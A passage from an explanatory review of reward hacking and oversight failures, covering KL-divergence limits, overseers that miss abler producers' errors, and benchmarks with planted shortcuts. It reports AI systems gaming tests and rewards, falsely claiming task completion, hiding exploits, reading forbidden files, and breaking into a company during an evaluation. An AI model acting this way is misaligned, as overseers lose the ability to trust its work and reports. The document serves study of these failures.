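A small change to this example makes optimisation harmful. If the noise affects only outputs with a true reward between −2 and −1, selecting for ever higher scores lowers the average true reward from 0 to −1. Unbiased, light-tailed errors can therefore cause overoptimisation if they are larger for bad outputs than for good ones. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

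To find out which kind of tail real reward models' scores have, they tested Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Most of the scores looked approximately normal, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

They also used an automated attack to search for text that Starling overrated. The best result scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the probability of Llama writing it was about e^−1,340. Raising that probability to 1% would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward, so this was not the kind of low-divergence exploit that the first theorem describes.

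These results suggest light-tailed errors but cannot establish them. The tests measured rewards because the errors were unknown, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2,000 possible sequences.

Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy tails, useless producers with high proxy rewards exist close to the starting model, but training may not find them, so they do not call catastrophic Goodhart inevitable. Under an ordinary KL penalty, they think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence will both keep growing, in which case the true reward could grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, because making an exploit more severe may then be an easier way to raise the proxy reward than improving quality.

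A bounded or light-tailed reward function would prevent this failure. But bounding the reward can create a new error if the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### What a low error rate is worth

Yes-or-no rewards rule out enormous errors, but a KL budget can still allow a producer to make nothing but mistakes. Suppose that the overseer wrongly passes a set of bad outputs with a total starting probability of p. If the producer comes to write only outputs from this set, in their original proportions, each becomes 1/p times as probable and the KL divergence is log(1/p), as with the stock phrase in the earlier example. Moving only half of the outputs into the set is much cheaper:

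| Starting probability of the set | Cost of moving half of all outputs into it | Cost of moving all outputs into it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 nats | 2.3 nats |
| 1% | 1.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 0.1% | 2.8 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 0.0001% | 6.2 nats | 13.8 nats |

With a budget of 6.9 nats, training can make all of a model's outputs fall in a set that made up 0.1% of its outputs at the start. So if an overseer wrongly passes one in a thousand of the starting model's outputs, that budget does not rule out a trained model whose outputs are all wrong and all pass.

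With a budget of just 1 nat, developers can guarantee that no more than 10% of the optimised model's outputs come from the faulty set only if the starting model's probability of producing such outputs is below about two in a million. To establish this with 95% confidence, they would have to check about 1.7 million of the starting model's outputs without finding a single wrongful pass. With a budget of 6.9 nats, the starting probability would have to be below one in 10^31, which nobody could check by sampling.

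A budget usually limits the average over prompts, which weakens the guarantee further. With an average of 0.69 nats, the producer can change by 6.9 nats on a tenth of the prompts and stay unchanged on the rest.

The calculation shows only what is reachable. Correct answers pass too, and the reward does not favour wrong ones. Mroueh gives the formula for the best producer under a KL penalty, which multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. The probabilities of all passing outputs therefore rise by the same factor. If wrongly passed answers start at 0.1%, they will make up 0.2% of the passes when correct answers start at 50%, but 91% when correct answers start at 0.01%.

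A low error rate thus protects well on questions the starting model can often answer, but very little on those it almost never can. Even that protection assumes that training reaches the ideal solution. In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, a trigger that was rare at first took over completely.

### Staying close to a model that imitates people

A KL limit also relies on the starting model rarely doing anything seriously wrong. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this condition can fail even if the model learned only from people who never behave badly. They analyse an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how those people act and gives more weight to simpler ones.

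In a situation unlike anything in its training data, the imitator cannot rule out behaviour that the people it imitates would never choose. One hypothesis is that they act normally until some new kind of event occurs and then do whatever maximises the reward. If describing this exception takes Δ extra bits, the hypothesis gets at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the corresponding ordinary hypothesis. A producer can then adopt the behaviour with a divergence from the imitator of about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. This is the same log(1/p) as before, with p = 2^−Δ.

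More training data barely helps, because the exception has to begin with an event that has not yet happened, and the simplest such event becomes more complex only extremely slowly as the data grows. The bound also covers the producer's whole lifetime, so one unusual event at any time may be enough.

A producer can be close to the imitator but far from the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator takes it one time in a million. A producer that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the people.

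Real language models are not ideal imitators, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. They fine-tuned a producer with a KL penalty towards the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The producer exploited the fact that Mixtral did not readily rule out simple behaviour, and the result was bad but not catastrophic. In theory, starting from an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain would avoid the problem. Cohen and colleagues propose this but could not test it, because the ideal version is impossible to compute.

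### Limits based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from something that developers can more easily measure, the correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward over the starting model's behaviour. They count a proxy as hacked if optimising it leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. If G_true and G_proxy are the gains in the two rewards, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the starting model, their theorem is

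G_true ≥ (1/ρ) · (G_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

The χ² divergence measures how far the producer has moved. It is the average, over the producer's outputs, of how many times more probable each output has become, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so large increases in probability add much less to it. When the faulty output in the earlier example rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, the KL divergence was 0.006 but the χ² divergence was about 1.

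Suppose that a starting model answers 20% of questions correctly, and that a checker passes every correct answer plus a set of wrong ones with a total probability of 0.1%. The correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward is then 0.997. Two producers can both earn a perfect proxy reward but have very different χ² divergences from the starting model. The first writes all the passing answers in their original proportions. Its divergence is about 4, and the theorem guarantees a true reward of at least 0.94. The second writes only the wrong answers that pass. Its divergence is 999, and the guarantee falls to about 0, which matches the true reward it earns.

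The theorem gives developers a figure to calculate after training, but does not guarantee that optimisation will help. If the figure is positive, the true reward has risen. To calculate it, they need the correlation and the proxy's standard deviation, which they can estimate by carefully judging a sample of the starting model's outputs. This approach is reasonable for yes-or-no rewards, although when the correlation is near 1, the result is sensitive to small errors in the estimate.

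For unbounded rewards, a sample can be badly misleading. In the example with the error of 10,000, a sample of 10,000 outputs would probably show a perfect correlation. If the true reward had a standard deviation of 1, the actual correlation would be about 0.1.

Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the limit to the producer's occupancy measure instead of its choice of actions. In a task with many steps, this measure describes how often the producer reaches each situation and takes each action there, with later steps usually counting for less. In one of their simulations, a controller gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A controller that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the starting policy in its choice of actions, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. A limit on the occupancy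 measure would detect this. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit on the choice of actions alone can give a general guarantee for such tasks. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two kinds of limit are equivalent.

They tested the approach in five settings. The table shows the true reward in two of them, with the insulin figures in thousands. The language model's true reward comes from a larger reward model.

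| Training | Insulin control | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no limit | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on the occupancy measure | −47.6 | 16.94 |

Limiting the occupancy measure clearly helped with insulin control, where training on the true reward reached only −43.4. For the language model, the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Both results use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and developers could not normally observe that reward. The occupancy results also rely on a second network to estimate the divergence, so the theorem's guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

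### Limits on training, selection and prompts

Developers can also limit the ways a producer changes. Wahi compares training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompt. If developers know the largest gap possible at each KL divergence, then limiting the divergence also limits the gap. This is true by definition, but finding the largest gap for a real overseer is difficult.

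A second result is that if one method can produce every output distribution that another can, its largest possible gap is at least as great. Developers would have to show that this condition holds for their particular model and budget, and they still could not infer from it which method finds an exploit first.

How far a method can move the model from its starting point does not by itself determine how large the gap between reward and true value can become. In Wahi's counterexample, the starting model writes three outputs with equal probability, all worthless, and the overseer wrongly gives one of them a reward of 1. One method can move the model 0.280 nats, but only away from the overrated output, so its largest gap is the starting value of 0.33. Another can move the model only 0.013 nats, but towards that output, and its gap reaches 0.40.

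For selection, the number of draws gives a better guarantee than a limit on divergence does. Suppose again that the overseer wrongly passes a set of outputs with a starting probability of 0.1%, and that the system picks the best of 16. The chosen output can come from that set only if at least one of the 16 draws does, which happens 1.6% of the time. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats, but a KL limit of that size would, on its own, allow up to 36% of outputs to come from the set. Mroueh's limit on the χ² divergence for best-of-n, (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), reduces this to 8.6%. Developers know the number of draws exactly, so they need to estimate only the starting probability.

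Limits on prompts are the easiest to check but guarantee the least. Reviewers can read a prompt and count its words or edits, but one added line can change every response. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Developers have to measure the producer's outputs to learn how much a new prompt has changed its behaviour, and companies that host models don't always provide the probabilities needed to calculate the divergence.

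Separate limits may also fail when developers combine methods. Suppose a new prompt raises the wrongly passed set from 0.1% to 10% of outputs, and the system then picks the best of 16 outputs. If the overseer scores outputs in the set highest, 81% of the final answers will come from it. The limit for best-of-16 still holds, but only relative to the model with the new prompt. KL divergences from successive steps do not generally add up to a limit on the total, so developers have to compare the combined system with the original model.

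## Why the problem grows when the producer is abler than its overseer

Keeping a producer close to its starting model helps only if the overseer judges that model's outputs well. This is harder to ensure when the producer works on tasks that its overseer could not do alone. The argument that oversight errors then become more serious has three steps:

1. On a task beyond the overseer's ability, the true reward is scarce, because nobody can cheaply find out which outputs are good.
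2. Optimisation makes an output more common if the overseer passes it, whether or not it is good.
3. The mistakes that remain after optimisation are therefore mostly ones that the overseer misses.

### What selection does to mistakes

Suppose a producer's answers are right, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. The overseer passes every right answer, 10% of the obvious mistakes and 90% of the subtle ones. After each round, the producer learns to write each kind of answer as often as it appeared among those that passed. At the start, subtle mistakes make up 10% of its answers, and right answers make up 40% on an easier task but only 1% on a harder one.

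| Rounds of selection | Easier task: right answers | Easier task: mistakes caught | Harder task: right answers | Harder task: mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 77% | 1% | 82% |
| 1 | 74% | 39% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 15% | 10% | 18% |

Selection improves the answers on both tasks, so the argument doesn't imply that optimisation makes a producer worse. But the overseer catches a much smaller share of the remaining mistakes, even though its standards haven't changed. This does limited harm on the easier task, where most answers are now right. On the harder task, subtle mistakes were ten times as common as right answers before selection, and they now make up 81% of all answers. The overseer would approve 84% of all answers on this task, though only 10% are right.

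### Tasks without a cheap check

The first step of the argument does not hold for every difficult task. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check them by multiplying. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and one from convex optimisation, where a short certificate can prove that a proposed solution is the best possible. An overseer can judge such outputs reliably even if it could never have produced them. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) argues that checking is easier than producing for some claims but not all. False claims are easy to detect if, for example, they break a rule of arithmetic or a formal specification.

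Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, but Bowkis and colleagues focus on those where human judgement is systematically wrong. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

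We may eventually learn the answer to a fuzzy question, as happened with the aether, but a training run needs rewards now. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI safety research may not be able to wait for later evidence to correct its errors, because the first clear sign of a mistake could be the deployment of a dangerous system.

Even when there is an easy way to check a solution, the overseer may not use it. Zhou and colleagues found that language models tend to check a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results. When models wrongly rejected correct solutions to hard problems, 39.1% of their written checks contained a mistake in their own solution. An overseer that works this way gains little when checking a solution is easier than producing one.

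### Less visible mistakes

Zhou and colleagues also measured how the producer's ability affects the overseer. In their study, 14 open models and GPT-4o each served as both a generator, which solves problems, and a verifier, which judges solutions without an answer key. The maths part of the study had 2,347 problems. The main measure was the true-negative rate, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejects.

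As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator (true-negative rates of 0.68 and 0.17). The comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. The pattern held for nearly all the verifiers, and also on general knowledge and verbal reasoning.

A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, which offsets some of this. If the weaker model got 40% of problems right and the stronger one 80%, a verifier with these true-negative rates would wrongly accept about 19 of every 100 solutions from the weaker model and 17 from the stronger one, even though the stronger model would make only a third as many mistakes.

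Weak models' mistakes are probably easier to catch because they show on the surface, as when a model contradicts itself. A strong model that goes wrong early tends to carry the error through consistently, so the result looks like a sound solution. Zhou and colleagues had another AI model look for surface errors, and it found fewer in the work of stronger generators.

A simple inequality shows why this limits any overseer. Let P₊ be the distribution of what the overseer can perceive in good outputs, and P₋ the distribution of what it can perceive in bad ones. Youden's index J, introduced earlier as 1 minus the two error rates, is also the probability of accepting a good output minus the probability of accepting a bad one. It therefore satisfies

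J ≤ TV(P₊, P₋)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* appeals to a bound of this kind. Suppose an overseer can tell only whether a solution contradicts itself, and that 5% of right solutions do. If 40% of a weak model's wrong solutions contradict themselves, J can be at most 0.35. If only 10% of a strong model's do, J can be at most 0.05, whatever rule the overseer follows. More time, better tools or more knowledge can raise the limit by letting the overseer perceive more.

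Faulty answer keys might explain part of the fall that Zhou and colleagues measured, because a strong model's correct answer is counted as a mistake when the key is wrong. But for this to explain the whole fall, three quarters of Qwen3-32B's apparent mistakes would have to be correct answers.

A more serious limitation is that the study compared different models, not one model at different stages of training. Gupta and Joshi describe a result closer to what the selection argument predicts. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, there was no such trend. The model may also have been running out of real improvements to make, so the rise does not necessarily mean that individual mistakes became harder to spot.

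### People judging a trained model

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Each programming problem had 34 tests on average, and the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest.

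They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and did not know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF. The table shows how often they were wrong overall and how often they accepted a wrong output.

| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
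|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After RLHF, the share of outputs that the judges approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort doesn't explain the result. Those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test a judge wrote. When the researchers instead trained models on the true reward, correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less.

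The study no longer provides good evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that major bugs in the study's code made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

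The original paper also gives reasons for caution. Its summary of the training data lists the questions and answer options as the model's input, but not the passages. If the model never saw the passages, it had little chance to learn to answer better and could raise its reward mainly by arguing better. The programming reward was also lenient by design, although Wen and colleagues found that it agreed with their human judges almost as well as the judges agreed with one another. The human results may still show that people can become worse at judging a model after it trains on a badly flawed reward, but they do not show how often this happens in practice.

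*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports higher approval alongside lower honesty. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of responses, a 48% increase. In the Marketplace test, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, evasive wording and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These results support the claim that training can reward misleading language, but they do not show that the problem is worse with abler models.

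### Stumbling on an error and representing the overseer

As with the arithmetic model, a producer can exploit an error without any information about its overseer. In a 2017 experiment, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to move between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to hold the ball. Trial and error is enough to explain this behavior too.

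A more capable producer might also represent what its overseer will accept separately from what is right. Such a producer could work out an exploit it had never tried. If developers fixed that exploit, it could deliberately look for another, whereas a producer that had found the first one by chance would have to find the next by chance too.

Anthropic built a model of this kind on purpose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a language model about exploitable errors in the reward models used for RLHF, then trained it to exploit them. Four teams of people investigated the model to test whether auditors could discover a hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a similar model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, that exploits reward-model biases and conceals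 that it does so. These models show that a producer can learn facts about its overseer's errors and act on them, but not that ordinary training would create such a producer, because the researchers supplied both the facts and the incentive.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for such knowledge in models that nobody had taught about their overseer. They had noticed larger models reasoning explicitly about the proxy reward during training. In their main experiment, they trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. For example, a program could return an object that compares as equal to whatever the test expects. They did not tell the model about these loopholes. A complete set of tests supplied the true reward.

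At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs. They asked it whether each program solved its problem, whether it would pass the tests, and how it might pass them without solving the problem. Two other AI models scored the answers. The model became able to answer the three questions in that order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. It began to cheat frequently only at about step 164. By the end of training, the model's own programs passed 86% of the faulty tests but only 12% of the complete ones.

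The model's reasoning about cheating also changed. At step 40, it described 82% of a fixed set of cheating programs as correct solutions. By step 200, it described only 14% as correct and 74% as wrong. This suggests that a producer can find an exploit before identifying it as one.

At about step 180, the researchers made copies of the model and changed the tests for each. For some copies, the new tests left only one of the three loopholes open, and these copies soon concentrated on it. Their answers about that loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before they began using it more. Another copy trained on the true reward, and its cheating fell from 40% of programs to 3%. Yet it still did about as well on the questions about cheating, and when the faulty tests returned, it resumed frequent cheating after only 22 steps.

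This fast relapse is weaker evidence of a stored representation than it seems. The copy was still cheating on 3% of programs, probably far more often than the original model did before training, so ordinary reinforcement had more cheating to act on. Beigi and colleagues found more direct evidence by identifying patterns in the model's internal activity that went with the three abilities, then suppressing them. This reduced cheating by 26 percentage points and lowered coding accuracy only from 61% to 59%. It also reduced partly correct solutions that passed the faulty tests, so its effect was not limited to cheating.

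All of this happened in coding tasks whose loopholes the researchers knew about. A model that can explain how to fool a test may also have no tendency to do so, as the copy trained on the true reward nearly showed. But interest in the evaluator has also been reported outside such experiments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly motivated by learning how the evaluation's scorer worked.

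### Mistakes in AI-made research

Bowkis and colleagues apply the selection argument to a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of the research needed to make their successors safe. Each round of research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the research agents intends any harm.

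They give four reasons why mistakes in AI-made research may escape review more often than mistakes in human research:

- Training for human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Human researchers also want to please reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the pressure on AI agents to be greater.
- AI agents may make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is about.
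- A solution may depend on arguments that no human reviewer can follow.
- Agents that share weights, training data and training methods may make the same mistakes, so one agent's agreement with another is weak evidence that either is right.

They add that AI agents may produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. These are predictions, and many current failures are easy to catch. In the tests they cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed its task in 29% of samples. Both figures come from developers who noticed the behaviour. The figures show that models make this kind of mistake, but not how many other mistakes go unnoticed.

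Even correct research can lead to a wrong assessment if the people or agents combining the results misjudge how much those results depend on one another. Suppose that ten experiments all suggest that a new model is safe. Each had a 0.9 probability of suggesting this if the model was safe and a 0.3 probability if it was scheming, and the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand. If the experiments are independent, the evidence favours safety by 3¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000.

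Now suppose that all ten experiments rely on one assumption about how AI models work that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, each experiment suggests safety with probability 0.9 whether or not the model is scheming. Given that 10% chance, the evidence favours safety by only about 10 to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 1 in 11. Further experiments that rely on the same assumption can hardly reduce this probability.

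An assessor who knew about the shared assumption could allow for it, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about dependencies that nobody has noticed, including ones that exist across a whole group of papers but not between any two of them. Relying on a few key papers would make the dependencies easier to trace, but someone would have to choose the papers, and reviewers may be unable to check that choice. Debate and other methods that divide a question into parts face the same difficulty when the answers to the parts are uncertain and depend on one another.

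### Noisy labels, better overseers and larger producers

One objection to the selection argument is that neural networks can learn well from very unreliable labels. Image classifiers can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. This might suggest that a producer trained on imperfect judgements would be only slightly worse than one trained on perfect ones.

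This works because the random labels differ from one another. If an image of a 4 has one correct label and twenty spread evenly over the ten digits, three of its labels are "4" and each other digit has two, so the correct label is still the most common. But if the people labelling the images often read a certain kind of 4 as a 9, then "9" may be the most common label for those images, and a network that learns the labels well will learn the mistake. A producer can also learn to write more of the outputs that its overseer gets wrong, whereas the classifier can't choose which images it receives.

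The objection is stronger for language models as developers train them today. These models learn most of their abilities by predicting text, and RLHF then adjusts their behaviour. A model might therefore learn to reason about quality much as a good human judge would, without modelling the judge. Whether it does depends on how training generalises, which the selection argument does not establish. But pretraining text also contains much information about how people make mistakes, so pretraining could make exploits easier to find.

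Overseers also improve, but this helps less when the problems are hard or the producer is strong. Zhou and colleagues found that better problem-solvers were steadily better verifiers on maths problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, the verifiers' balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. When strong models wrote the solutions, GPT-4o was not much more useful as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B.

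A better judge may also change which errors a producer exploits. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, producers learned to fool non-reasoning judges of every size. Producers trained with reasoning judges learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger model standing in for the true reward. One of them reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing test this way, which an experimenter who trusted the stronger model would have counted as success. The medical rubrics show that a stronger judge can prevent some exploitation, but greater general ability doesn't guarantee that a judge has fewer errors that a particular producer can exploit.

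Gao and colleagues found that the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same for their larger producer as for their smaller one. Of all the results, this fits the argument least well, since it is direct evidence from optimisation that a larger producer does not automatically exploit its overseer more. But the argument predicts a wider gap only if the extra ability lets the producer reach new triggers or represent its overseer, and Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate an overseer actively. Their comparison therefore does not show what happens when a producer can manipulate its overseer, or when it works on tasks that its overseer cannot do.

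## How the gap between reward and truth is measured

Researchers can rarely observe the true reward, so every measured gap depends on what they use in its place, such as a stronger evaluator, answers they already know, or a shortcut they planted. These methods miss different errors, and the same model can do well on one and badly on another.

### A stronger evaluator

Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model as their reference. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly used stronger models as the reference for answers graded with checklists. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either a weak AI judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) deciding which criteria each answer met. Three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same checklists to the same answers.

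Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They calculated the share of these, weighted by importance, that all three reference judges rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

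Producers with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the reference judges than the 7-billion-parameter producer. But when they trained on medical questions with the weak judge, their share of wrong credits rose by about the same amount, 25 percentage points.

These figures are shares of new credits only, so they can rise while the number of mistakes falls. If an early check finds 100 new credits, 39 of them wrong, and a late one finds 20, 13 of them wrong, the share rises from 39% to 65% while the number of mistakes falls by two thirds. HealthBench provides better evidence that the weak judge did harm. Physicians wrote its checklists, and the researchers used another model to do the scoring. With the weak judge, the producer's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the strong judge it kept nearly all of its gain.

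The two training judges made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the 53,447 wrong credits, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the exact claim.

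The reference judges may not be much better than the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and scientific experts, the reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Some of the 15–28% of credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. The researchers regard their figures as lower bounds because a credit counts as correct if even one reference judge approves it. But the figures are lower bounds only if the three judges are rarely wrong together, and at the average error correlation that Kohli measured, three judges are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones.

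A producer can also learn to fool the reference judge. If J_ref is the average score from the reference judge, the gap that researchers measure is

Ĵ − J_ref = (Ĵ − J) − (J_ref − J)

The measured gap is the real gap (the proxy reward minus the true reward) minus the reference judge's own error. Suppose the true reward is 0.4, the proxy reward is 0.9 and the reference judge gives 0.85. The measured gap is then 0.05, but the real one is 0.5. Something like this happened with the creative-writing producer described earlier, when both the judge that trained it and the stronger model that evaluated it overrated its outputs.

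A reference judge that uses the same checklist will also miss whatever the checklist leaves out. As described earlier, after medical training with the strong judge, the reference judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist. When they judged without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of questions. About 90% of the checklists' weight was for including something in the answer, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

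Overall quality fell by about 1 point on a seven-point scale after training with the strong judge, compared with 2.26 points after training with the weak judge. But the verdicts made without a checklist also depend on instructions. The researchers had told the judges to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors, so the result partly reflects the researchers' view of quality.

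### Known answers and known flaws

Hidden tests avoid some of these problems. Researchers withhold answers or test cases from training and check the producer's outputs against them, as Beigi and colleagues did with their complete set of programming tests. These tests miss faults they don't cover, and they usually can't distinguish a solution from a lucky guess or a copied answer.

One way to measure the gap is to change the prompt slightly and check whether the model still answers correctly. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, trained a model on maths problems whose prompts contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. They then replaced the ID with a wrong answer. If the model was right with the correct ID but failed with the wrong one, they concluded that it had relied on the leak. The trained model got 67.9%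 of problems right when the prompt leaked the answer, but only 5.7% counted as truly solved. A model trained without leaks solved 48.4%. The test may be slightly too strict, since a wrong ID could also confuse a model that could otherwise solve the problem.

An overseer can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Most studies of scalable oversight record only whether the judge accepted or rejected a solution. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) provides five datasets, in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Each contains long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or annotated with their specific errors. Researchers can use these annotations to check whether a judge, or a model that criticises solutions for the judge, has found the real flaw.

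A judge that rejects flawed solutions for the wrong reason may stop rejecting them as the producer is trained. Suppose a judge rejects 80% of flawed solutions but identifies the real flaw in only half of those, perhaps rejecting the rest for their clumsy wording. If the producer learns to write more smoothly, the judge may then catch only 40% of flawed solutions, and the original 80% rate alone would not be enough to predict this drop.

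Some of the flawed solutions in *FindTheFlaws* contain mistakes that models made on questions chosen for their difficulty, and others contain errors that models inserted on request and people then reviewed. None came from a producer trained to deceive a judge. The solutions test whether a judge can find expert-level mistakes, an ability it needs to resist such a producer but which may not be enough.

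### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also build a shortcut into a task and record which models take it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with a benchmark called Hack-Verifiable TextArena. It adds a simulated file system to 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship, and hides ways to cheat in it. A program monitors every action, so nobody has to judge whether cheating occurred. The table shows the average rates for twelve models:

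| What the researchers planted | What counts as cheating | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| A file containing the solution | Reading it | 12.7% |
| A bug in the game's code | Exploiting it | 34.8% |
| A file containing the opponent's instructions | Reading it | 17.5% |
| A file that adds text to the opponent's prompt | Writing to it | 3.8% |

On average, the models cheated at least once in 17.2% of three-game runs, so the rate per game could be anywhere from 5.7% to 17.2%. In further experiments with five of the models, cheating generally became more common as the games became harder. Telling models not to cheat reduced it but did not stop it.

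Some of the apparent cheating may have been innocent. The standard prompt gave the rules of the game but did not forbid models to open other files, and just reading a planted file counted as cheating. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open one out of curiosity, but they argue that many cases were deliberate, because models that cheated once at Wordle nearly always did so again, and some wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules. The program also misses any way of cheating that the researchers did not plant.

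Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, put the shortcut in the data instead. AI agents had to write a program that made predictions from a table of numbers, and they could see its score on a public test. The researchers kept back a second test without the shortcut. In one task, each row belonged to an entity, such as a user, and the value to predict was

y = β · x + b + noise

where x is the row's features, β is a set of weights that the program can learn, and b is an offset specific to that entity. The features give no information about b. But the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can look up an entity's past values and recover its offset. On the hidden test every entity is new, and looking up past values is useless.

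A second task had near-copies of the public test rows in the training data. In a third, the labels were set by coin flip, so no program could reliably beat 50% without cheating. Two AI judges examined each submitted program and its scores on both tests. Across seven agents, 57.1% of the judges' verdicts were that the agent had cheated. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copy task and 16.3% on the coin-flip task.

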